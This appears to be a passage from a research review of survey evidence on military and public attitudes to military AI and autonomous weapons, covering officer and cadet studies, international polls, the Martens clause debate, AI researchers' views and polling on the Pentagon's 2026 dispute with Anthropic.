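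Officers trusted singleton warfare least, with trust 18.8% lower than in the baseline group. Trust in mosaic warfare, where humans keep control of strategic decisions, was 10.5% lower. Support for singleton warfare was also about 18% below the baseline. But the officers supported minotaur warfare more than any other type, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko concludes that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their preferences.

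The averages alone don't establish that conclusion. Average support can be higher than average trust even if no officer approves of something they distrust. An officer who rates trust at 4 and support at 5 adds to the gap but feels no conflict. Finding out how common approval without trust is would require counting the officers who rate trust below the midpoint and support above it.

In a podcast discussion with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko attributes the gap to military culture, because senior leaders keep telling officers that AI will be decisive. Officers may instead have decided for themselves that faster targeting is worth some unreliability. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Lushenko also describes a survey of US Army chaplains in which some considered a use of drones legitimate but supported it less, so approval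 can be lower than other favourable judgements as well as higher.

Competition with other countries may affect approval more than trust. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a technology didn't change their trust in it. This makes sense, because a rival's adoption doesn't make a technology more reliable, though it could still be a reason to adopt it. In the scenario experiment, however, officers who feared falling behind in an arms race also tended to trust AI more. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because officers who are impressed by AI both trust it and fear its use by others.

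### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the conjoint experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian US universities. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

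This is consistent with the West Point cadets' doubts about AI's accuracy, since someone can expect a system to make mistakes and accept them for the sake of winning. But it weakens the case that cadets in general are more cautious than other people. The two groups of cadets also had different training.

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI more. Kahn and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that cadets trust AI in theory but have conservative views about its proper use and oversight. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow warned against deferring to young people just because they grew up with digital technology. People used to a technology may understand it better, or they may have stopped noticing its flaws.

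The gap between cadets and senior officers could come from age, rank or experience. The cadets were younger and had never commanded troops in war. They also had less education, and better-educated officers trusted AI less in Lushenko's scenario experiment. Comparing young officers with older ones of the same rank would help separate these causes.

### Serving beside autonomous weapons

In early 2019 researchers asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy in a team with robots to carry out a combat mission. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe four versions of the robots, with increasing independence:

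- When a human controlled every function, 3.3% of the trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy.
- When the robot performed some preprogrammed functions under human control, 6.0% were.
- When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in defined areas, a slim majority of 51.7% were still willing or somewhat willing.
- When the robot was fully autonomous, opposition was highest, and only 13.2% were plainly willing.

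Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling to deploy beside fully autonomous weapons. Their own figures for each service don't support this. The unwilling or somewhat unwilling made up 48.2% of army trainees, 50% of air force trainees and 41.9% of navy trainees. Weighted by the size of each group, that is

(0.45 × 48.2) + (0.33 × 50) + (0.22 × 41.9) = 47.4%.

Slightly less than half were therefore unwilling. There is a majority only if one adds the trainees who were uncertain, and uncertainty isn't refusal.

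The trainees also rated how important 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks were to their willingness to deploy. The benefits they most often called important were reducing harm to Australian forces, to allied personnel and to civilians, each chosen by 83% to 89%. Fewer than 12% said the same of reducing harm to enemy fighters. Lower costs, which military planners often mention, were important to only 26.5%.

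More than 86% of the trainees considered mistakes in identifying targets an important risk, 83% safety and 75.5% the loss of human control. Fewer considered problems of accountability (59.4%) or harm to the unity of a military team (45.4%) important. The trainees seem to have worried more about whether the robots would work safely than about who would be held responsible if they didn't.

These ratings don't show whether the trainees thought the benefits outweigh the risks. The trainees rated how much each consideration mattered, not how likely or large the benefit or harm would be. A trainee could rate safety as important because she expects autonomous weapons to be dangerous, or because safety would matter to her with any weapon.

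The wording may also have affected the answers. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the milder descriptions could apply to equipment Australia's forces already use, such as remotely controlled gun turrets. They suggest that the idea of a robot using lethal force made some trainees wary even when a human controlled it. Trainees also rated the four versions together, which would have drawn their attention to the change in autonomy and may have widened the differences in their answers. Showing each trainee only one version would avoid this.

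### Finnish officers

Officers in Finland, which borders Russia, have more immediate reasons to think about war. Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Of those invited, 134 (69%) replied, an unusually high response rate. The respondents had typically served for ten to fifteen years and came from all branches of the armed forces and from the Border Guard.

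The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided that humans stayed involved in decisions. Many objected to a statement that proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring, because they thought the limit would deliberately weaken their own forces. By autumn 2025, most written comments favoured using AI as widely as possible. The officers often gave Russia's use of AI as a reason. This fits the idea that competition affects approval, though the comments don't prove what caused the officers' views.

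When asked if they could rely directly on an AI system's picture of the battlefield, many service members said they could if the system had passed enough tests and they understood how it worked. Others thought AI might become trustworthy but wasn't yet.

Another statement was that AI could run limited operations by itself and give orders to soldiers. Many officers insisted that a human must make decisions about lethal force and take responsibility for them. Some suggested that AI could give orders to autonomous machines but not to people. This view is nearly the opposite of minotaur warfare, which the American officers supported more than the other types. The scenarios may not have led the American officers to picture taking orders from a machine, whereas the Finnish statement explicitly mentioned such orders.

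Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' condition as keeping a human "on the loop", able to intervene. But some officers wanted a human to have the last word on every decision, which is closer to having one "in the loop".

Officers in the survey were also told to assume that each proposal was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This removes two common reasons to object, so the officers would probably be less willing to approve the same uses without those assumptions.

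### Are soldiers more favourable than civilians?

Of these studies, only the one at West Point asked soldiers and civilians the same questions. Cadets were more positive than the civilians about AI's uses, but more worried about its dangers and less impressed by its accuracy. These differences may not come from being in the military, because the two groups also differed in other ways.

Sex probably explains only part of the 15-point gap between cadets and civilians in net agreement that AI has beneficial applications. Women, who tend to be less positive about AI, made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians. But to explain the whole gap, net agreement would have to be about 52 points higher among men than among women (15.2 / 0.29), which is implausible for so mild a statement. The cadets were also more likely to have studied science or engineering (59% against 36%) and scored about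 twice as high on questions about AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several such differences when they compared mistakes in the aircraft exercise, but not when they compared attitudes.

A bigger problem is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on familiarity with new technology. This is a good defence of the exercise but a weaker defence of the attitude questions. Young Americans became much more concerned about AI between those years, so civilians surveyed in 2025 might have been as worried about its dangers as the cadets were. They might also have seen more good uses for it.

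The civilians' nationalities matter too, because opinions about AI vary widely between countries and "sinister" may be hard to translate exactly. Comparing the cadets only with Americans from the 2022 survey would help, but if the nine countries contributed equally to the civilian sample, only about 78 of the 702 civilians were American. The margin of error for a group that small is about 11 points.

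Comparisons between separate surveys are even less reliable. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2019 poll in which 59% of Australians opposed autonomous weapons, compared with the 47% of trainee officers who were unwilling to deploy alongside them. The poll was about using the weapons, while the trainees were asked about serving with them, so the lower figure doesn't show that the military is more favourable. A trainee might oppose autonomous weapons and still be willing to deploy with them if ordered to.

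An officer's job may also affect which systems she trusts. The Modern War Institute article describes a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers who directed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. Averages for the military as a whole could hide similar disagreements about AI, and the studies of officers and cadets leave out enlisted soldiers, who make up most of an army.

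The claim that soldiers are more favourable to AI than civilians therefore remains unproven. The West Point results are reasonable evidence that one group of future officers saw many uses for AI without trusting it blindly. To test the claim, researchers would need to ask soldiers and civilians in the same country the same questions in the same month, and compare people of similar age, sex and education. With random samples of about 400 in each group, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points.

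## Autonomous weapons and other military uses

In polls of more than 20 countries, about six in ten civilians opposed weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. But many people change their answer when a pollster adds that the weapons would protect soldiers, make fewer mistakes than humans or match a rival's weapons. People are more accepting of other military uses of AI, such as analysing satellite images.

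### The campaign's polls

The best-known figures come from Ipsos polls that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned. In December 2018 Ipsos questioned 500 to 1,000 people online in each of 26 countries. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, reported that 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure.

Ipsos first told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons. It explained that the weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike today's drones, and then asked how people felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". The description is fairly clear and avoids the phrase "killer robots", but it raises a moral question and gives no reason why an army might want the weapons. It is also impossible to tell from the answers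 whether people disliked autonomy in particular or weapons in general.

Ipsos has put nearly the same question three times:

| Survey | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 – January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The campaign took the 5-point rise between 2017 and 2018 as a sign that opinion was hardening. The three countries added in 2018 don't explain the rise, because opposition in them averaged 61%, the same as elsewhere. But about 4 of the 5 points came from six countries: China (up 24 points), Turkey (21), France, Poland and Hungary (13 each) and South Korea (12). A change of 24 points in two years is unusually large, and Human Rights Watch mentions that Ipsos slightly revised the question between the two surveys. Opinion therefore hardened in at most some of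 these countries, and it had stopped hardening by the third survey.

Opinion in 2018 was more evenly divided in the countries whose governments resisted a ban. Autonomous weapons were opposed by 52% of Americans, 54% of Britons and 59% of Russians. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that support was highest in India, at 50%, and Israel, at 41%, where opposition was also 41%.

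In Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 66% of opponents objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% that they might have technical failures and 24% that they would be illegal.

*Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reports a YouGov survey in ten European countries that asked whether the respondent's country should work towards an international ban. The results can't be added to the Ipsos series, which asked a different question, because someone may dislike the weapons and still doubt that rivals would obey a ban.

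### Protecting troops and matching rivals

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and found that about 55% opposed them. She also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. According to the political science site Good Authority, most supporters hoped the weapons would save American lives, and few mentioned foreign civilians.

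Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers who later compared West Point cadets with civilians, tested whether reasons like these could change people's minds. He randomly assigned Americans to groups that got different information before they answered. Some read that autonomous weapons would protect US troops, and some read that the weapons were either more effective than other weapons or no more effective. In a comparison group that got no such information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) concludes that support rises significantly when the weapons seem more necessary. The participants were a convenience sample, which makes the 48% less reliable as an estimate of public opinion but matters less for the differences between the randomly assigned groups.

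The behaviour of rivals has a similar effect. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, polled 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018, as reported by the defence news site C4ISRNET (2018). Asked whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, 30% said yes, 38% said no and 32% were unsure. When Brookings added that adversaries were already developing them, 45% said yes and 25% said no. The undecided share barely changed, so the rise in support was matched mainly by a fall in opposition.

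Gallup found almost the same shift in 2025 when it asked specifically about autonomous weapons. Americans opposed developing them by 48% to 39%, but support rose 14 points to 53% if other nations developed them first, compared with a 15-point rise in the Brookings poll. Horowitz told an audience at Colgate University that people's moral qualms go away "all of a sudden" when adversaries have the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The Gallup result suggests this is too strong, since nearly half of Americans still didn't support developing the weapons in that case.

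It isn't obvious which version of the question is the better measure. Several countries are already investing in weapons with less human control, so the version that mentions rivals may be closer to the choice governments face. But that version also gives respondents an argument for building the weapons and none against.

Opposition has been fairly stable in surveys without any such prompt. Between 48% and 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in Carpenter's survey, Horowitz's comparison group, the 2018 Ipsos poll and Gallup's 2025 survey. The surveys used different wording and samples, so small changes could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

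### The argument from public conscience

Campaigners have used the polls to argue that autonomous weapons would violate the laws of war. Their argument has three premises:

1. The laws of war forbid methods of fighting that go against the "dictates of public conscience", even if no treaty mentions them. This rule, called the Martens clause, appears in the Hague Convention and in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions.
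2. Public opinion about a weapon shows what the public conscience dictates.
3. Most of the public opposes autonomous weapons.

If all three are true, using autonomous weapons would be unlawful even without a treaty. The argument also matters for any treaty, because governments decided in November 2026 to start developing international rules.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens clause forbids. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a study of American attitudes to autonomous drones, describes it as a prohibition but notes that interpretations differ. Carpenter describes it more weakly, as encouraging states to consider the public conscience when no rule yet exists. On her reading, public opposition is a reason to write a new rule, but it doesn't show that the weapons are already illegal.

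Horowitz mainly objects to the claim that the public opposes autonomous weapons. He argues that if opposition depends on what people have just read, it is "too early" to say that the weapons violate the public conscience. Few people have thought much about these weapons, so a poll may record a first reaction that would change once politicians began to debate them.

Horowitz presented his results at a UN meeting in Geneva in April 2015. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on military robots, replied to him there. In Asaro (2015), in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, the reply makes three points against Horowitz's conclusion:

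- Public opinion and public conscience are different things. Majorities can want unjust things, and opinions can shift while the moral principles beneath them, such as human dignity, stay the same.
- Horowitz had mixed up people's wish to protect their troops with their view of autonomous weapons. Someone who approves of a weapon because it saves soldiers hasn't necessarily accepted that a machine should decide whom to kill.
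- Another survey had given people more context than Horowitz did and still found opposition. The Open Roboethics initiative had also asked about remotely operated weapons, and most people who rejected autonomous ones said it was wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions.

The third point is the weakest. The Open Roboethics Initiative's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015) reports a survey of just over 1,000 volunteers from 54 countries and, despite its title, acknowledges that the responses weren't representative.

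The distinction between opinion and conscience is more persuasive, but it also weakens the campaigners' case. It implies that neither support nor opposition in a poll reveals the public conscience unless we know people's reasons. In the latest Ipsos survey, 61% opposed autonomous weapons and 66% of those said that machines should not be allowed to kill, or about 40% of everyone asked. Other opponents may have had moral reasons too, such as accountability, but the group known to object on moral grounds is smaller than the majority who oppose the weapons.

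Carpenter made a similar criticism in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She added that Horowitz's prompts were one-sided, because he told people that the weapons might save troops or work better, but never that they might malfunction or kill civilians. She wrote that a researcher could use the same method to find that opposition had grown, by describing weapons that attacked their own operators. She also pointed out that 50% of his respondents still opposed the weapons after reading the favourable prompts. Since 48% had opposed them without any prompt, the added support may have come mostly from people who had been unsure.

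Horowitz replied that he had left out unfavourable prompts because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed and he wanted to see how firmly. He expected unfavourable prompts to increase opposition. He also disputed her view that only moral beliefs count. The Martens clause doesn't say so, he argued, and protecting civilians can be a moral aim as well as a practical one. The same could be said of protecting soldiers.

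Despite their disagreement, both found more opposition than support when people had no extra information, and both accept that prompts can change people's answers. Horowitz also wrote that anyone who claims to speak for humanity should meet a high standard of proof, whether they say a weapon violates the public conscience or that it doesn't. The polls don't meet that standard for either claim, but they are better evidence for the narrower claim that a large share of the public has moral objections.

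### Fear of mistakes and objections in principle

A person may oppose autonomous weapons because she expects them to hit the wrong people, or because she thinks a machine should never decide to kill. Better technology could answer the first objection but not the second. *Algorithmic Aversion* tried to separate the two objections with an experiment on 999 Americans recruited from an online panel in June 2022.

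Participants read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could strike a suspected training camp with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot chose the target, or with an autonomous drone that chose the target itself. Both drones kept UN troops out of danger, so a wish to protect soldiers was no reason to prefer either one. This avoided the problem Asaro had raised.

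With no information about mistakes, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups read figures on how often each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. The study reports the effects as odds ratios, where

odds = share / (1 − share).

A share of 7% is odds of 0.075. When the two drones were equally error-prone, the odds doubled to about 0.15, or 13%. When the remote-controlled drone was modestly more error-prone, they rose tenfold to about 1.5, or 61%. Making it much more error-prone raised the share only to about 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (These shares are approximate, since they are worked out from the odds ratios.)

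Most people, then, would accept the autonomous drone if they believed it made fewer mistakes. But a separate sample of 300 Americans expected it to make more. On average, they estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

But about a third still chose the human pilot when this meant a much higher risk to civilians. Some of them may have missed the figures or not believed them. The rest probably hold something close to what campaigners mean by moral opposition. The 87% who chose the human pilot when the risks were equal are a poorer measure of such opposition, because they include people with only a slight preference.

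Accountability affected support less than its prominence in public debate would suggest. Telling participants that military officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths didn't make them noticeably more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another sample, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths the drone caused, but these people were no less likely to support it.

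Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting mistakes had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support for using autonomous weapons was higher overall in China.

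*Morally Opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) proposes four typical reactions to a new military technology, based on how people combine judgements of effectiveness and morality: operational outcome, moral outcome, moral instinct and technology scepticism. Someone guided by moral outcomes would presumably accept an autonomous weapon that spared more civilians, while someone guided by moral instinct would reject it anyway. Two large American surveys in the paper found that moral conviction was common, but opponents' reasons varied and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A single figure such as "61% opposed" therefore doesn't distinguish the opponents whom evidence could persuade from the rest.

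### Six military uses in nine countries

Until recently, pollsters asked about few military uses of AI besides autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covered a wider range. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users between January 28 and March 2, 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, China and Taiwan. The participants came from an online panel and matched each country's internet users in age, sex and region.

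They rated how appropriate six uses of military AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three uses involved lethal force and three didn't, and the AI's role increased from one use to the next within each set. The last column is a simple average of the nine national results.

| Use of AI | Lethal | UK | US | China | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | No | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
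| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying potential targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

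The paper gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but the correct midpoint is 4. The correction matters only for the British average for the fully autonomous system, which at 3.89 is below the midpoint, as the researchers write elsewhere in the paper. The other 53 national averages are all above 4, so the general finding of mild approval holds.

The fully autonomous system had the lowest rating in every country. Its average rating was 0.41 points lower than that of a system that suggests attack options, while the equivalent gap among the non-lethal uses was only 0.05 points. This fits the idea that people object most when a machine both kills and acts alone, but it doesn't prove it, because the uses also differ in other ways.

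Approval of the autonomous system seems to contradict the Ipsos polls, in which most people opposed such weapons. One reason for the difference may be that Jungherr and colleagues described a *defence* system that destroys enemy *units*, which sounds more like shooting down drones than attacking people. They expect an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. Participants also weren't told about any moral debate, and they rated the system alongside five milder uses. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have changed opinion too, but the surveys' questions differ too much to show whether it did.

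The same participants strongly agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. In the United States, average agreement was 6.05 out of 7, yet Americans rated the autonomous system at 4.31. In Spain, the figures were 6.09 and 4.87. Many people evidently didn't apply the principle to the autonomous system, perhaps because they didn't think of destroying enemy units as a life-and-death decision.

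The averages may also overstate approval, because people who strongly objected to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no answer about any of the six uses. The share who said they couldn't assess any of them ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

### What predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge military AI mainly as a kind of AI, as a moral question about machines that kill, or as a kind of military power. They measured each attitude with several questions and estimated

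support = national baseline + β₁ × AI benefits + β₂ × AI risks + β₃ × principled opposition + β₄ × hawkishness + other terms.

Hawkishness means accepting military force as a tool of policy. The other variables include trust in major powers, confidence in the international order, age, sex and education. Each β is the expected change in support, in points on the seven-point scale, when the corresponding attitude rises by one standard deviation and the other variables stay the same.

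| Attitude | All six uses | Non-lethal uses | Lethal uses | Fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has benefits for society | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Hawkishness | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AI has risks for society | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

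Belief in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support for every kind of use. Someone who scored 6 for benefits would be expected to rate the six uses about 1.35 points higher than an otherwise similar person who scored 3. Principled opposition made almost no difference to support overall, but it clearly reduced support for the fully autonomous system. This makes sense because a person who thinks machines should never decide to kill has no particular reason to object to software that analyzes satellite images.

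Even for the autonomous system, belief in AI's benefits mattered about four times as much as principled opposition. A campaign against killer robots may therefore do little to turn people against military AI in general. But these are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that persuading people of AI's benefits would make them support its military use.

The four questions about benefits covered economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters and threats to humanity. None was about respondents' own experience of AI, so the answers don't show that everyday experience, even with "smart toasters", matters more than fear of killer robots, as the researchers suggest it may. A person who expects AI to help governments manage crises may simply find it easy to believe that it would help armies too.

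Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries rather than between individuals within them, and differences in the measured attitudes accounted for nearly half of that 5%. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive, as were Americans and Britons who trusted the United States. In Finland, expected support was only about 0.3 points higher among people who completely distrusted Russia than among those who completely trusted it.

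### Why people who see more risk are more supportive

Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use. They found the opposite, and the link was strongest for the fully autonomous system. They offer three possible explanations:

- **Rivalry.** Some people may fear AI because it is powerful, and conclude that their country can't afford to be without it if others have it. This fits the rise in support when Brookings and Gallup mentioned rivals.
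- **Importance.** A high risk rating may partly mean that someone considers AI important, in which case the same person could also expect it to be useful in war. General liking for AI, as in the affect heuristic, could then do more than perceived risk to decide whether she supports it.
- **Familiarity.** People who know more about AI may see more of both its risks and its benefits.

The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Some people may also give high ratings on any scale, which would link the two answers even if the opinions behind them were unrelated. This could also explain why people with more confidence in the international order wanted military AI more, when the researchers had expected the opposite. Principled opponents of lethal autonomy were also slightly more favourable to non-lethal uses, which is hard to explain otherwise. The researchers removed participants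 who rushed or gave identical answers throughout, but that wouldn't exclude people with a milder habit of choosing high numbers.

An experiment could test the rivalry explanation by telling a random half of participants that an adversary had deployed a particular system. If the explanation is right, the news should increase support most among people who see AI as risky. Public worry about AI may not turn into opposition to its military use.

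### AI researchers

AI researchers are far more positive about AI than the public is, but this does not extend to its military use, and they are much less comfortable with the armed forces. The most detailed evidence is now seven years old. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021) surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019, all of whom had published at one of two leading conferences. The response rate was 17%.

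The researchers rated their support for other researchers in their country working on military applications, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Each rated two of the three applications below.

| Application | Average | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

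The public also found autonomous killing the least acceptable use in 2026. But the researchers were judging whether their colleagues should do the work. Someone might accept an army's use of autonomous weapons and still not want AI researchers to build them.

Some 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These figures probably overstate how many would act, since it is easier to say this in a survey than to do it. Still, in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google didn't renew the contract. In the survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

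Distrust of the armed forces may explain part of the difference between researchers and the public. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average. The American public rated it at 1.56, among the highest scores for any institution.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey published in 2020 by Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University, in which AI professionals in the United States were likewise more opposed to battlefield work than to other military work. The closest thing to an update is a 2024 question by O'Donovan's team about research funding, in which researchers gave military AI a clearly lower priority than healthcare and education. The question didn't separate weapons from logistics, so it can't show whether researchers' views of autonomous weapons have changed since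 2019.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In late February 2026, eight years after Project Maven, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic's leaders refused to let the military use the models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. At least three organisations polled Americans about the dispute or the issues behind it within about two weeks.

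*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports a February 25 poll of 1,976 adults. In the poll, 49% wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, and 21% favoured deployment. Because "developing" a weapon can mean researching or deploying it, some of the 39% who supported developing autonomous weapons in Gallup's poll may have wanted only research.

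Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8 for ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI, while 11% disagreed. A smaller majority, 57%, disagreed that AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide to take a life without a human making the final decision, while 29% agreed.

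The two results differ by 18 points, although both seem to measure support for human control. Agreement bias would produce this kind of gap, because agreeing meant supporting human control in one question and rejecting it in the other. At least 4% of respondents agreed with both statements, which someone could do consistently by wanting human judgement in general but allowing an exception for incoming missiles. The title of the sponsor's press release, ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), matches the more favourable result. The 57% is a better estimate of how many people rule out autonomous killing altogether.

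Americans also tended to side with the company. In ITIF's poll, 47% said penalising Anthropic was government overreach, and 29% said it was necessary for national security. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters, surveyed from March 8 to 12, sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

These answers are weaker evidence of opinion about autonomous weapons than they look. Anthropic's two conditions were presented together, so a voter who cared only about surveillance would have sided with the company too. Naming Hegseth may also have led people to answer along party lines. Someone can also oppose autonomous weapons but think elected governments, not companies, should decide whether to have them.

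## Officials and legislators

Legislators and officials decide how police forces, schools and armies may use AI, but researchers have rarely asked them whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Most surveys of policymakers cover regulation or particular uses of AI, and a policymaker who wants strict rules may still expect AI to do more good than harm.

### Local officials in the United States

In October 2020 the research organisation CivicPulse surveyed 690 American local officials. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) weights their answers to represent local officials nationwide.

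The officials said how far they supported each of nine uses of AI, and could answer "no opinion". They didn't give an overall opinion of AI. The table shows net support (in favour minus against) for eight of the uses.

| Use of AI | Net support | Party more in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 | No clear difference |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 | No clear difference |
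| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 | Republicans |
| Responding to emergency calls | +18 | Democrats |
| Use of military force | −12 | Republicans |
| Hiring and promoting local officials | −25 | No clear difference |
| Monitoring the population for illegal behaviour | −27 | No clear difference |
| Deciding prison sentences | −32 | No clear difference |

The ninth use, decisions about the transplant list, also had more opponents than supporters, and Democrats were more favourable to it. Horowitz and Kahn used a lenient test for the party differences, so chance could easily have produced one of the four.

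Officials could also support a technology more while worrying about it more. On a five-point scale, their average support was 3.14 for self-driving cars and 2.96 for autonomous surgery, yet they were more worried about the safety of the cars. (The paper describes 1 as the most supportive answer, but its interpretation only makes sense if 5 was.)

A later survey covered local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also gains in innovation and infrastructure. Democrats supported regulation more consistently across both years, while Republican support grew to a majority by 2023. This shift does not necessarily mean that Republicans became more negative about AI itself.

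### State legislators

For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. One question was how far respondents agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks for society generally. The article uses this question mainly in a statistical analysis of what divides legislators, and its clearest results concern five particular uses of AI.

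Legislators read an argument for and an argument against each use of AI, then chose one of four answers. Two were that the risks were greater, and two were that the benefits were greater. One answer in each pair also included a need for careful management or regulation, so legislators could ask for rules even if they thought the benefits were greater.

The table shows the share who said the risks outweigh the benefits. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, so the last column is an estimate that weights each party by its share of all state legislators.

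| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | All legislators (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 45% |
| Product, news and social media recommendations | 53% | 48% | 50% |
| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% | 33% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| Automating labour | 30% | 18% | 23% |

The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error for the difference between the parties is about 18 points. The gaps on weapons and policing are well beyond that, but the gap on labour isn't.

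Attitudes to the police and the armed forces probably explain the two large gaps better than attitudes to AI do. Among the general public at the time, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life, the reverse of what the legislators' answers on policing and weapons would suggest.

Colorado legislators' votes also varied with the use of AI being regulated. In 2021 they split along party lines over a bill on AI in insurance pricing, which insurers opposed and civil rights groups supported. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won more Republican votes, including those of some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported the second bill, and only two witnesses testified against it.

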